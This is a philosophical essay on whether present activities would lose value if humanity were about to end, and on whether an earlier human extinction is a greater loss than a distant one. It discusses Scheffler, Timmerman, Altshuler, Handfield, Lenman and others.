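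For many people, though, the calm may depend on a false belief. Schubert and colleagues cite two earlier surveys in which a slight majority did not think humanity would go extinct. Most of those who did thought it would take at least 500 years. If the physicists are right, anyone who is calm because she expects humanity to last forever is making a factual mistake, and Scheffler's defence does not apply to her. The surveys also cast doubt on the assumption that most people have accepted humanity's eventual end, since many may not believe in it.

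People who know that humanity will end but feel nothing about it may be failing to take in what they know, even though they have no false belief. But this is a fault only if the knowledge ought to affect them, as a patient's diagnosis ought to affect his holiday plans. If the distant end gives us no reason for dismay, they have not overlooked anything. So to tell whether their calm is a fault, we have to ask what reasons the distant end gives us, even if no such reason explains why they are calm.

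Dismay at a near end is easier to assess because it often depends on beliefs about particular activities. A pianist in the infertile world might stop practising because she thinks music needs future listeners, and that belief may be false.

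## Does what we do now need people after us?

Whether that pianist is right about music depends on what music would lose if humanity's end were near. A cure for cancer, a play, a wedding and a glass of wine would lose different things, so no single answer is likely to be right for all of them.

### What the drug can show

One of Scheffler's arguments applies to every activity at once. He imagines a choice between restoring future generations and taking a drug that makes people believe there will be some. Before taking the drug, the pianist would expect it to make her playing seem worthwhile again without making it so.

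This does not tell us whether she is right about music, because someone with a silly belief would respond in the same way. A painter might think that pictures begun on a Friday are worthless. If we offered her a drug that would convince her it was Thursday, she would refuse it, because the picture would still have been begun on a Friday. Her refusal would be consistent with her belief, but it would not be evidence that the belief is true.

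So the drug example shows at most that people think the worth of their work depends on later people. To show that it does, Scheffler has to say what the work would lose. He is as confident that efforts to keep a community going would lose their point as he is about earthquake safety. His doubtful cases include the historian of Bulgaria's wars and a political philosopher who no longer sees the point of writing more articles about John Rawls's difference principle. The philosopher may have discovered that the value of his articles depended on their place in an ongoing human history, or he may have noticed that there were already enough articles on the subject.

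### Cures, buildings and rhinos

Almost everyone accepts that a near end would ruin some long-term work. Timmerman, who thinks Scheffler's view is too bleak, calls a project future-oriented if it mainly aims to benefit people who do not yet exist, and present-oriented if it mainly aims to affect people who do. A project can be both. He says a project's meaningfulness depends partly on how much it benefits beings who matter morally. On that principle, cancer research would lose most of its value if humanity were about to end.

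Some of it would survive, though. A trial of a treatment that might give today's patients two more years would be as urgent as ever, while basic work on how tumours begin might not be worth starting. Similarly, Altshuler notes that the greatest benefits of campaigns against racial discrimination may come long after the campaigners have died, but that change often comes in small steps, which benefit people alive now. Timmerman also accepts that Frankfurt may be right that difficult research is worth something in itself, so he says only that a near end would greatly weaken the reasons for it.

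Timmerman thinks that rather little of what people do is like cancer research. He cites a list of the most common American jobs in each income bracket, all of which appear to serve people who are already alive. According to Altshuler, Scheffler replies in his 2018 book *Why Worry About Future Generations?* that people who have the means to take part in longer-term projects often do. Both may be right. A lorry driver who delivers this week's groceries may also raise money for a new village hall. A list of jobs would leave out his fundraising, but the fundraising gives us no reason to think he would stop caring about his deliveries if no one were going to live after us.

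Some long-term work needs a future, but not one with people in it. Altshuler's *Bootstrapping the Afterlife* gives the example of protecting the African rhino from human beings. If an asteroid is going to destroy the planet, there is little point in protecting rhinos. But if people have become infertile, the work becomes more urgent and has a definite end, since the rhinos only have to outlast us.

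### Children and traditions

People facing the asteroid could still have children, but Scheffler doubts they would want to as much, knowing that the children would die within thirty days of their parents. This reason for not having children gets stronger as the end approaches. If a woman has a son at thirty and lives to eighty-five, he will die at fifty-five, which many parents in history would have thought a fairly long life. If he has a son at thirty too, that boy will die at twenty-five.

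Children who already exist would still need raising in the infertile world. A four-year-old would need someone to teach him to read, and he might live another eighty years. Timmerman expects more people would adopt. That would help some would-be parents, but only for a while, because within eighteen years there would be no children left.

Scheffler also distinguishes projects that aim to keep a tradition going from projects that simply make use of what it offers. If a bell-ringer trains apprentices so that the village will always have ringers, she is trying to keep the tradition going, and humanity's near end would make her fail. She can still use the tradition by ringing for a wedding on Saturday, because that doesn't depend on there being ringers after her. Scheffler thinks that many activities of both kinds would come to seem less important, but his argument is much stronger for the training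 than for the wedding.

Altshuler suggests that it is hard to value an activity for long without wanting it to last. Someone may take up brewing for fun, but he finds it hard to imagine her becoming passionate about it without wanting others to carry on the craft. Scheffler gives a general reason for this when he says there is "something approaching a conceptual connection" between valuing a thing and wanting it to last.

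Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, doubts that valuing a thing requires wanting to preserve it. Childhood may be valuable, but it would be misguided to want to remain a child forever. Cholbi finds the reverse claim more plausible: if someone wants to preserve a thing, she presumably values it. If he is right, the brewer's wish for successors shows that she values brewing, but she could value it just as much without the wish. Humanity's near end would frustrate that wish, but until then she would still have the beer and the people who drink it.

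A tradition also needs later people to take an interest in it. Altshuler argues that if an entirely different culture replaced ours and had no interest in anything we had done, our lives would lose their meaning, much as they would in the doomsday scenario. He knows that nationalists say similar things about immigration, and he answers that cultures normally merge gradually, so newcomers can use and build on what they find. This is a good answer to the nationalists, but his original claim is too strong. It implies that people whose culture vanished without heirs three thousand years ago lived meaningless lives, even though they fed their children and looked after their sick.

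### The playwright and the ice sculpture

The philosophers disagree more sharply about work made for an audience. Timmerman describes a brilliant playwright who is writing her latest masterpiece when she learns that soon after her death nobody will be left to read, perform or enjoy a play. If Scheffler is right, she will think it less worthwhile to finish the play. She has certainly lost all the later productions. But if she is forty, she may still have several decades of audiences, the only ones she would ever have met.

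Timmerman tests whether the loss of later people matters in itself by imagining a project to which they would contribute nothing. Alice, a sculptor, has a commission to carve a grand ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. The sculpture will melt by dawn, nobody may photograph or film it, and the guests will not discuss it with anyone else. While carving it, Alice learns that humanity has become infertile. The same guests will still admire the sculpture in the same way and as much as she expected. Timmerman thinks she would be mistaken to value her work less, although he admits that this is a matter of intuition on which reasonable people disagree.

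The example works because the sculpture was never going to influence anyone later. If Alice's work has still lost value, the only explanation left is Scheffler's suggestion that it got some of its value from belonging to a tradition with a future. That is hard to believe here. Sculptors will stop carving ice at some point after Alice dies, but it is not clear how that affects the sculpture the guests are looking at.

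The example doesn't extend to everything artists make. People build a cathedral to stand for centuries, and a near end would defeat that purpose. The playwright's play for living audiences is like the sculpture, but her hope of revivals in two hundred years is like the cathedral. She has reason to be disappointed about the revivals, but also good reason to finish the play.

Frankfurt argues more broadly that the news would not affect anything we value for its own sake. Producing a marvellous painting, string quartet or novel, he says, might be "enormously satisfying to the artist" even if nobody survived to admire it. Altshuler, who quotes this, replies that we can value a thing without wanting to do the work of making it. He imagines Frankfurt alone on an island with a quill and a scroll, knowing that the sea will swallow the island soon after his death, before anyone can find it. Altshuler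 asks whether Frankfurt would still write his reply to Scheffler, and suspects that most of us would not. We might find the problem as interesting as ever but be unable to make ourselves write.

The island example removes contemporaries as well as later readers, so it gives Altshuler's claim less support than he needs. He recognizes this and suggests that artists want approval to continue over time because otherwise they cannot tell good work from a passing fad. But lasting approval is evidence that a play is good, and the play would be no worse if humanity ended before that evidence existed. His point about motivation is stronger. Most art takes long, hard work, and a playwright who believed in her play might still struggle to finish it. That would be a problem for her, but it would not show that the play wasn't worth writing.

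### Knowledge, pleasure and Monopoly

A retired teacher who finally understands quantum mechanics has learned something without discovering anything new, so she doesn't need later physicists to build on her work. Scheffler doubts whether such understanding would still reward people if no one came after us, and he extends this doubt even to eating an excellent meal. He draws on P. D. James's novel, in which the Oxford don Theo Faron tries to take pleasure in books, music, food, wine and nature. He rarely feels any, and when he does, he can hardly distinguish it from pain.

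If people would react as Theo does, that would matter more for wine than for physics. A teacher who understands quantum mechanics but is too miserable to care still understands it. But most of the value of a glass of wine lies in enjoying it, so someone who can't enjoy it has lost what was good about it. Even then, the cause is low spirits, not a discovery that wine needs future drinkers, and someone who cheered up would not be mistaken to enjoy it. Whether bodily pleasures would survive therefore depends almost entirely on how people would feel. Scheffler expects this to vary more from person to person than it does for cancer research.

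Friendship is less at risk. Scheffler thinks it might suffer if friends lost their outside interests, but he also expects people to value each other more as a source of comfort and solidarity. Nobody disputes that people would still want relief from severe pain.

Games matter too little to depend on later people, whereas relief from pain matters too much. Learning that humanity is dying out would not make it pointless to put a hotel on a Monopoly square, because in the relevant sense it was pointless already. But Scheffler is unsure whether people would go on playing. He thinks games appeal to us partly as a rest from things that really matter, which are difficult and can go wrong. If few things seemed to matter any more, people might have nothing to rest from. Or they might play more than ever, because pretending that something mattered was the best they could do.

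Which of these happened would depend on how much else had kept its value. A man who has spent the day caring for elderly neighbours has plenty to rest from, and may be glad of a game of cards. If Wolf is right that caring for others would still be worthwhile, people would have much the same reasons to play as they do now.

### Changing course

Humanity's near end could ruin someone's main project without making her life worse, if she took up another that was good enough. Timmerman argues that most people could do this. He counts a person as compensated if her new projects make her life at least as valuable as she reasonably expected before she learned that the end was near. He assumes that most people have many years left and that the population starts at its present size.

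One of his reasons is that, as he reads the evidence on jobs, most people would not lose much. He adds that there would be new things to do, since many people would need therapists and others would need advisers to help them change careers. Johansson (2015), in *The Importance of a Good Ending*, suggests that Scheffler underestimates how much it matters that things end well. Timmerman mentions that the last people might work to secure a good ending for civilisation, a project no earlier generation could have had.

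He also thinks that people would no longer have to make sacrifices for posterity. They could drive inefficient cars, fly to distant places on holiday and use as much water as they liked on golf courses. This would make their lives more comfortable, he says, though not necessarily more meaningful. But he goes too far when he claims there would be no moral reason to care about the environment. In the infertile world, the youngest children would have most of a century ahead of them and would have to live with the results. Timmerman also stipulates that all sentient life ends with the last human being. Without that assumption, surviving animals such as rhinos would be another moral reason to care about the environment.

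Timmerman's main argument concerns global poverty. By the figures he uses, over a billion people live in extreme poverty. If a cancer researcher resigned, someone equally able would probably take her place, so the search for a cure would lose little. But too few people are willing to give money and time to fighting poverty, and he thinks even someone with a moderate income to spare could save hundreds of lives. The researcher might therefore do more good after the news than she would ever have done in her laboratory.

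One objection is obvious: she could have done this anyway. Timmerman replies that what matters is what she would have done. If I knock my chocolate ice cream on the floor and then find that I prefer the vanilla, the accident was good for me, even though I could have chosen vanilla from the start. This seems right, but it means that compensation depends on people having missed their best opportunities. Someone who already gave as much as she could to the poor and spent her time on cancer research would lose the research and might find nothing better to replace it. The opportunities would also shrink, because Timmerman's typical beneficiary is a child who lives to adulthood, and infertility would soon leave no children to save.

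Timmerman concludes only that a near end need not be bad overall for most people. He grants that it would be bad for those who could change course but didn't. He doesn't claim that people's old projects would keep their value, since the researcher changes course because her project has lost much of its point. His argument is best understood as a reply to general despair. Even if the researcher is right to lose confidence in one activity, she would be wrong to conclude that nothing is worth doing.

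She may also be right to lament the change. Timmerman borrows a case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan in which you are twenty and have a disease that will kill you within five years. A treatment would give you about sixty more years, and those years would be better than your whole life would be without it. But it would erase your memory and radically change your character and values. Timmerman thinks that even if you ought to take the treatment, it makes sense to regret losing the future that matters to you as you are now. A scientist who becomes a fundraiser changes much less, but she too may have to become someone who cares about different things. Her regret would be reasonable even if her life were no worse overall.

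### Living on through other people

These arguments are about what each activity would lose. Two earlier writers give a more general reason why people might need successors, and Altshuler compares both writers with Scheffler.

Morgenthau thought that what we do now needs people after us because we die. In his editorial on nuclear war, he argued that as people stop believing in an immortal soul, they try instead to live on in what they leave behind. Peasants and craftsmen do this, and so do the founders of empires. He thought nuclear war would deny them this, and that even heroism would lose its meaning because so many people would die and no historians would be left to record it.

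Someone who works mainly to live on in this way has good reason to lose heart at a near end. But Morgenthau says that life gets only "one of its meanings" from what we make of death, so it can have others. His argument also fits badly with calm about the distant end. He writes that a creative man may be mortal "but humanity is not", and if humanity is mortal too, nobody becomes immortal through their works. Altshuler concedes that we would then have only longevity. Anyone who still wants immortality has as much reason as Alvy had to worry about the distant end, while those who can be content with longevity have to say how much is enough.

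Simone de Beauvoir, the French existentialist, wrote about a related problem during the Nazi occupation. We cannot avoid acting, but as soon as we finish one project we have to start another, so it is unclear what the point of the first was. She thought serving God could not answer this, because people must decide for themselves what God wants. Serving humanity could not either, because people want opposing things, and whoever works for some of them works against others. Her answer was that a project can be a "point of departure" for other people. For example, an engineer may build a bridge that others use in ways she never considered. Committing ourselves to a project means hoping that others will be free to take it up, so we have reason to want them to be free and to have what they need.

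A critic might ask why a pointless project should gain a point when somebody else adopts it. Altshuler replies that, on Beauvoir's view, others only have to be able to take the project up. They may ignore it, or use it in ways its author would have hated. But then people already alive will often be enough. In the infertile world, people would still cross the engineer's bridge, and younger colleagues could continue her work after her death. Beauvoir's argument shows that our projects need other people, but it gives little reason to think that they need generation after generation.

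Altshuler himself thinks that we care about later people largely because they let part of us survive. He draws on Parfit, who held that survival is a matter of degree. Parfit thought some connections between a person's experiences and later ones continue after her death, through other people's memories of her and her influence on them. Altshuler also points out that we have adapted our projects to short lives. We can accomplish so little in one lifetime that it makes sense to join projects that others will continue.

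This suggests that our activities may need time, which later generations supply because we don't live long enough ourselves. Hiller illustrates a similar possibility with a traveller who crosses a desert without water, carrying a dozen apples and a dozen oranges. Losing the apples is no disaster while she still has the oranges, but losing the oranges as well will kill her. That doesn't make the oranges more valuable, because if she had lost them first, the apples would have kept her alive.

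Hiller thinks Scheffler makes this mistake when he concludes that the existence of later people matters more to us than our own survival. We have already lost the chance of living indefinitely, so the infertility scenario takes away the only long future we had left. The scenario shows how bad it would be to have neither long lives nor later generations, but not which of the two is worth more. The same point applies to activities such as cancer research. If everyone now alive could expect to live ten thousand years, a researcher would have time to find a cure and billions of people to give it to, even if no more children were born.

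### Scheffler's later view

In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Scheffler says more about what later people do for us and why we should care about them. Altshuler reports that he includes activities that help us make sense of our society and where it might be going, such as an interest in history or art. He also says that people want to feel part of something larger than themselves. Altshuler thinks this is at least partly true even of people who play baseball at weekends or volunteer at the local library.

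According to Altshuler, the book gives several reasons for looking after future generations. We need them to preserve what we value. Since we depend on them for much of the value in our lives, we have reason to give them something valuable in return. And our many efforts to leave things for later people show that we love humanity. The last reason would still hold even if critics showed that our activities depend on successors much less than Scheffler thinks, since people can love those they don't depend on.

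The library helps show how much we depend on people after us. A volunteer may be proud to help an institution that existed before her and will outlast her, and a near end would take that away. But on Tuesday she finds a large-print thriller for a man who can no longer read ordinary type, and he enjoys it whether or not the library has a future. If she stopped going, she would let the loss of the smaller part of the value outweigh the larger part that remains. Altshuler says that Scheffler and his critics often disagree about how many activities would keep their value and how much of it they would keep. In the graded model, this is a disagreement about what fraction of the value comes from successors, and for the library that fraction seems modest.

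Hiller does not object to the book's reasons for valuing later people. But he cites a 2021 reply in which Tina Rulli, like Wolf, defends the value of present lives even if no one comes after us. He also cites a review by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who argues that Scheffler's best arguments are closer than Scheffler supposes to classical utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about as much well-being as possible.

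Cholbi had already argued that people with very different values from Scheffler's could care just as much about humanity's future. Scheffler thinks our reactions to doomsday suggest that we value more than experiences, that we don't care only about the best overall outcome, that we want what we value to last, and that we want a personal connection with the future. Cholbi describes someone with none of these attitudes. She cares only about how good people's experiences are, and wants the total to be as high as possible. She doesn't think of her life as a story, so she doesn't need later generations to carry it on. She could still be distressed by what the last generation would go through, and hope that humanity survives because more good lives would make the world better.

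Cholbi presents these values as an alternative basis for Scheffler's conjecture, but they support only part of it. They explain why this woman would want humanity to continue, but not why she would lose confidence in what she was doing if it were about to end. The patient she treats today would benefit just as much whether or not humanity continued. Her reason for wanting a longer human future is the good in later lives, and Cholbi accepts that this reason depends on whether those lives would be good enough to make the world better.

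## Is it a greater loss if humanity ends sooner?

A doctor in the infertile world could go on treating patients with full confidence and still be very sorry that humanity was ending. She might also be much sorrier about this than she would be about an end billions of years away. For that difference to make sense, a sooner end has to be a greater loss, and it is hard to say what the loss consists of.

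In most imagined extinctions, much of the harm comes from the dying out itself, with its famine, violence and early deaths. But humanity could end with or without these at any date. If they were all that was bad about extinction, a gentle end next century would be no worse than a gentle end in a billion years. A sooner end is a greater loss only if the absence of people afterwards is also bad. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought it was. He did not object to celibacy as such, but he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

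The obvious reply is that nobody will be there to mind. Epicurus argued that death should not concern us, because we and our death never exist at the same time. A popular essay, *The Extinction of the Human Species Won't Matter*, extends this to *Homo sapiens*, arguing that a species has even less of an interest in surviving than a person does because it has no projects. In *A good exit*, the philosopher Toby Handfield rejects Epicurus's reasoning, arguing that death is bad for someone who would otherwise have had more good years, whether or not she is around to miss them.

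This answers Epicurus about individuals, but early extinction is different because the people who would have come later never exist to lose anything. If their absence is a loss, it makes the world worse without being worse for them.

### Somebody has to be last

The philosopher James Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that the date makes no difference from an impersonal standpoint. Humanity will end whatever we do, so some generation will be the last and will see its projects stop. If we put off the end by a thousand years, other people will suffer this misfortune instead of us. In a passage that Handfield quotes, Lenman writes that "it makes no very obvious difference" when such evils happen, given that they will happen sometime.

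Lenman still allows for dismay at a near end, which he compares to the feelings of a couple who planned to have children and discover that they cannot. They lose something they deeply wanted, even if the world is no worse for having one family fewer. In the same way, each generation has its own reasons to want successors. Trisel finds the impersonal part of this argument convincing but disputes the part about each generation's reasons, because he thinks most people can achieve most of their goals within their own lifetimes.

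Handfield points out that these reasons always favour delay. A later end benefits the generation that would have been last, and it does not leave the new last generation worse off, because its members would otherwise never have lived. So any generation that would be last has a reason to pass that misfortune on, even though some later generation will still suffer it.

Humanity will have a last generation whenever it ends, but more people will have lived if it ends later. Similarly, a ferry service that is going to close will have a last crossing, and somebody will arrive too late for it, whether it closes tomorrow or in ten years. But it will carry more passengers if it closes in ten years.

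### Fifty billion lives

In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people might still be born if humanity lasted another ten million years, assuming a steady population and lives of 100 years. His figures imply 50 million births a year, so delaying humanity's end by 1,000 years would add 50 billion lives. With a population of 8 billion and lives of 80 years, the same delay would add 100 billion.

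Both histories have a last generation, but one also contains 50 billion more people. Lenman's point about the last generation gives no reason to disregard these additional lives. To maintain that the date of humanity's end makes no impersonal difference, he has to deny that these lives make the outcome better.

Many philosophers would deny that an earlier end is a greater loss. Knutzen describes what John Broome calls the "intuition of neutrality", that adding a happy life makes the world neither better nor worse. Clifton, in *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?*, mentions a similar objection, commonly put as the claim that we have reason to make people happy, but not to make happy people. A couple who decide against a third child do not seem to make the world worse, even if the child would have had a good life. It is then hard to see how 50 billion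 missing children could make it worse.

The intuition is hard to maintain when the same person could be added in two ways. Suppose Ruth could be born with a chronic illness and have a life worth living, or be born healthy and have a better one. If a world without Ruth is exactly as good as a world where she is ill, and exactly as good as a world where she is healthy, then those two worlds must be equally good. But it is plainly better if she is healthy. Defenders of neutrality can consistently reply that worlds with and without Ruth are impossible to rank, rather than equally good. This is a weaker claim than Lenman's, because two outcomes that we cannot rank may still differ in ways that matter.

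The opposite view, that we should simply add up the happiness in all lives, implies that for any population of excellent lives there is a better one with vastly more lives barely worth living. Philosophers call this the repugnant conclusion. Clifton notes the related problem that a dystopia may contain more total happiness than a utopia, so the total does not explain why losing a utopian future would be terrible and losing a dystopian one would not.

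Handfield avoids choosing a complete theory by assuming only that it is better for a population to exist if everyone in it has a sufficiently good life, and worse if everyone has a sufficiently bad one. On this assumption, a delay is an improvement if the 50 billion would live well. Cholbi thinks his criticism of Scheffler also applies to Lenman, since a woman who cares impartially about good experiences has a reason to hope for a long future whichever generation she belongs to.

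Suppose humanity had died out a thousand years ago. On Lenman's view, the people alive then would have suffered a misfortune that a later generation will suffer anyway, and the earlier end would have been no worse impersonally. But this leaves out everyone who has fallen in love, learned to read or watched a child grow up since. We are hardly neutral judges, as we are glad to be here. Still, if those lives were good, it is hard to believe that they added nothing good to the world.

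### Lives and years

A longer history is not better merely for being longer. Handfield compares Mozart, who composed an enormous amount before dying young, with Haydn, whose similarly impressive output was spread over a long life. Many people would think Haydn's life was better even if the two achieved equally much. Handfield doubts that the same is true of a species, and Lenman gives a reason. Our own time will look like humanity's childhood if humanity lasts for countless millennia, and like its old age if it disappears tomorrow. Without a pattern that human history is supposed to follow, humanity's end cannot be tragic for coming early, as a person's death can.

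To test this, Handfield imagines two histories of humanity. In one, the population at any time is about that of New York, but humanity dies out quickly. In the other, the population is only about that of the English town of Swindon, but humanity lasts far longer. Each life in one history has an equally good counterpart in the other. Handfield sees no reason to prefer the longer history, and it is hard to find one that doesn't depend on an added difference, such as greater discoveries.

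This is a difficulty for the view that the value of humanity itself gives us a reason to extend the chain of generations, apart from the goodness of the lives in it. *Why prevent human extinction?* attributes this view to Scheffler's 2018 book. A defender would have to explain why a long chain with few people in each generation does more justice to humanity's value than a short chain with many.

The date of humanity's end is only a rough guide to the size of the loss. A later end is usually better because it allows more good lives, but a population half as large that lasted twice as long would include no more of them.

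Handfield also considers goods other than people's welfare. A longer future might let humanity reach a higher level of achievement, but this reason, like Knutzen's about unfinished work, no longer applies once people can achieve nothing higher. It may even become a reason against a longer future. Handfield quotes the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who says many people think Muhammad Ali's boxing career would have been better without his last, weaker fights.

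Another possible reason for delay is that beautiful things would survive longer, but Handfield thinks this matters very little once nobody is left to look at them. He imagines a meteorite that kills everyone and destroys every work of art. In a second version, the paintings in the Uffizi Gallery in Florence survive for some time afterwards, but one person gets a hard kick in the shins before the end. Handfield cannot believe that the unseen paintings would be worth the kick. If he is right, the loss of art is sad mostly because people will not see it.

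The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought we have reason to keep the particular valuable things we already have, even if we could replace them with better ones. This supports greater sorrow at a near end, which would destroy the languages, songs and customs that people now love. By the distant end, others will probably have replaced most of these. Losing those later ones will be just as sad, but for the people who love them then rather than for us.

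### Does distance in time make a loss smaller?

Economists often give future costs and benefits less weight than present ones. If we discounted a loss by 1 per cent for each year until it happened, a loss 1,000 years away would count for about 1/21,000 of the same loss now, because 1.01 multiplied by itself 1,000 times is roughly 21,000. A loss billions of years away would count for practically nothing, which seems to justify calm about the distant end very easily.

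It also makes a near end much less serious. At this rate, all of humanity's future years, however many there are, together count for no more than about 100 years of life now. Extinction today would therefore count as a loss of about a century, and extinction in 1,000 years as a loss of less than two days. Anyone who thinks losing a million years of good lives is far worse than losing a few centuries has to reject these figures.

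The more serious objection to discounting later lives is moral. If lives matter less simply because they come later, an official in the year 1026 should save one neighbour from a fever even if he must do it by burying something that will kill 20,000 people in 2026, since 20,000 deaths after 1,000 years count for slightly less than one immediate death. But the people who die in 2026 suffer just as much and lose just as many years as they would have if they had lived in his village, so their date of birth doesn't make their deaths less bad. Handfield observes that theories of a population's value generally don't take into account when and where the lives occur.

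We have good reasons to give some future benefits less weight, but not just because they come later. A future benefit may never arrive, or may go to people who are richer and need it less. If humanity had a 1 per cent chance of dying out each year, it would have only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting another millennium. That would be a reason to expect fewer future lives, but not to care less about any life that did occur. The puzzle about the near and distant ends treats both dates as certain, so doubt about whether future people will exist does not apply.

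The choice of discount rate also matters greatly. At 0.1 per cent a year, a loss 1,000 years away would still count for more than a third as much as a present one. We cannot work out the right rate from the passage of time alone.

People may reasonably feel more for those close to them than for remote strangers. A grandmother can fairly worry more about her grandson than about a boy who will live in the year 3000. This shows only that we may grieve less for some losses than for others of the same size. It explains little about the puzzle, because the people missing in the infertility scenario are also strangers whom nobody will ever meet.

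### What would have happened otherwise

A better defence of calm about the distant end depends on what humanity would miss. Handfield stresses that the alternative to extinction is extinction at some later time, not eternal life. If humanity ends in fifty years, it may miss billions of years in which people could have lived well. If it ends only when the last habitable places in the universe fail, it misses almost nothing, because it could not have lasted much longer. The distant end can therefore be a much smaller loss even if a life in five billion years matters as much as one today.

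However, this defence covers only ends that come close to the longest humanity could last. If an asteroid were going to wipe out a flourishing humanity in two billion years, when it could have had another three billion good years, the loss would be immense. We might still think about it calmly, but our reason could not be that little would be lost.

Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, considers an objection to any comparison of this kind. Suppose something kills everyone on a certain date. If it hadn't killed them then, perhaps it would have done so slightly later, so extinction on that date made little difference. By this reasoning, extinction could never be a catastrophe.

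Mogensen compares the doomsday scenario to a case from Jeff McMahan in which a bus kills a young woman who steps off a kerb without looking. To measure what she lost, it makes more sense to ask how her life would have gone if the bus had missed her than to imagine that she would otherwise have survived the collision with terrible injuries and died a few weeks later. Similarly, the loss in the doomsday scenario is everything that people might have done if the asteroid had passed by, not the few days they might have spent in the ruins.

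### When people should stop

Delay may not always be an improvement. Handfield thinks impartial reasons will almost certainly favour extinction in the end, while the last people's own reasons still favour carrying on. He sets out the conflict with a simple formula for the wellbeing of generation *i* when there are *n* generations altogether:

w<sub>i</sub>(n) = p<sub>i</sub> + s<sub>i</sub>(n)

The first term, p, stands for private goods, such as pleasure and health, which a generation produces and enjoys itself. The second, s, stands for shared goods, which a generation gets when later generations continue its projects. Either can be negative. For example, Handfield thinks our own lives might go less well if our descendants committed vicious injustices.

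Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one more generation would add 2 to our wellbeing by carrying on our work. Its private goods would be −10 because it would live in constant pain, and it would have no successors to make up for this. Our own wellbeing would give us a reason to create these people, even though it would be impartially better if they never lived. They might not even be able to say that we had made them worse off, since otherwise they would not have existed.

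Handfield says that hardship alone does not produce this conflict, because later generations might recover and flourish. So he does not think the present risks of climate change or nuclear war give us impartial reasons to die out. But recovery will be impossible once the stars are dying and usable energy is running out everywhere. Handfield concludes that people who survived until then could be sure that everyone still to be born would have a miserable life.

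The physics makes it certain that human life will become impossible, but less certain that it will become wretched first. As resources ran down, people might have fewer children, so that fewer people shared what was left. The last few thousand could live comfortably and stop having children before conditions became unbearable. But they might not. Handfield warns that each generation will feel its own reasons for continuing so strongly that people may fail to see when it is time to stop.

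If he is right, the distant end could be a mercy. Someone could be sorry that the good times could not last longer and still be glad that nobody tried to prolong them. A near end is different because we cannot be as certain that the lives it prevents would be bad.

### Would a longer future be good?

Fifty billion extra lives are a gain only if enough of them go well. Mogensen notes that Derek Parfit, in the last book published in his lifetime, would say only that our descendants "might, I believe, make the future very good", and that "might" falls far short of "will". The philosopher Toby Ord likewise describes an extraordinarily valuable future as something humanity could achieve, not as a forecast. A pessimist could agree that humanity has this potential but expect people to waste it.

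The philosopher David Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more people or other conscious beings. Todd May argues that people torment so many animals, and are so unlikely to stop, that we should take seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable.

The concern about animals is harder to dismiss than Benatar's general pessimism, because even someone who thinks most human lives are good can share it. A family may live happily for eighty years on food from animals that suffered badly. If the animals' suffering outweighs the family's happiness, another thousand years of such families would make the world worse. People could change how they treat animals, and some already have, but if others don't, a longer future would mean more animal suffering.

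Mogensen points out that the question is how the future would go if humanity survived, not whether the past was worth it. Someone could think that the wars and plagues of earlier centuries outweighed everything good in them and still expect the next thousand years to be better than an empty world.

A sooner end is a greater loss if the future would be good on balance. Nobody knows that it would, but sorrow can still be appropriate. Parents whose daughter dies at nine don't know that she would have been happy, but they can still mourn the life she might have had, because she had a good chance of a happy one. People who are more hopeful about humanity have more reason for sorrow at its near end.

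### Why greater sorrow need not be demoralising

Handfield's formula also helps show which losses could affect our confidence in our work. Shared goods depend on later people continuing what we started, so losing them can make some projects pointless. The loss from a near end also includes the private goods that later people would have enjoyed, but most of what we do now isn't meant to provide them. A near end could therefore prevent 50 billion happy lives without making it any less valuable to set a broken leg this afternoon.

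There are exceptions. A woman may spend her career trying to prevent human extinction so that billions more people can live. If she learns that extinction is certain and that she cannot delay it, she has reason to be heartbroken and also reason to stop, because her work can no longer achieve its aim. The size of the loss explains why that aim mattered so much, but the loss would not make her work pointless if she had been doing something else.

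Suppose a midwife delivers the last baby before everyone becomes infertile. She may grieve for the children who will never be born, and if their lives would have been good, she is right to grieve more than she would over an end in a billion years. But the baby still needs someone to clear his airway and keep him warm, and he may live for eighty years.
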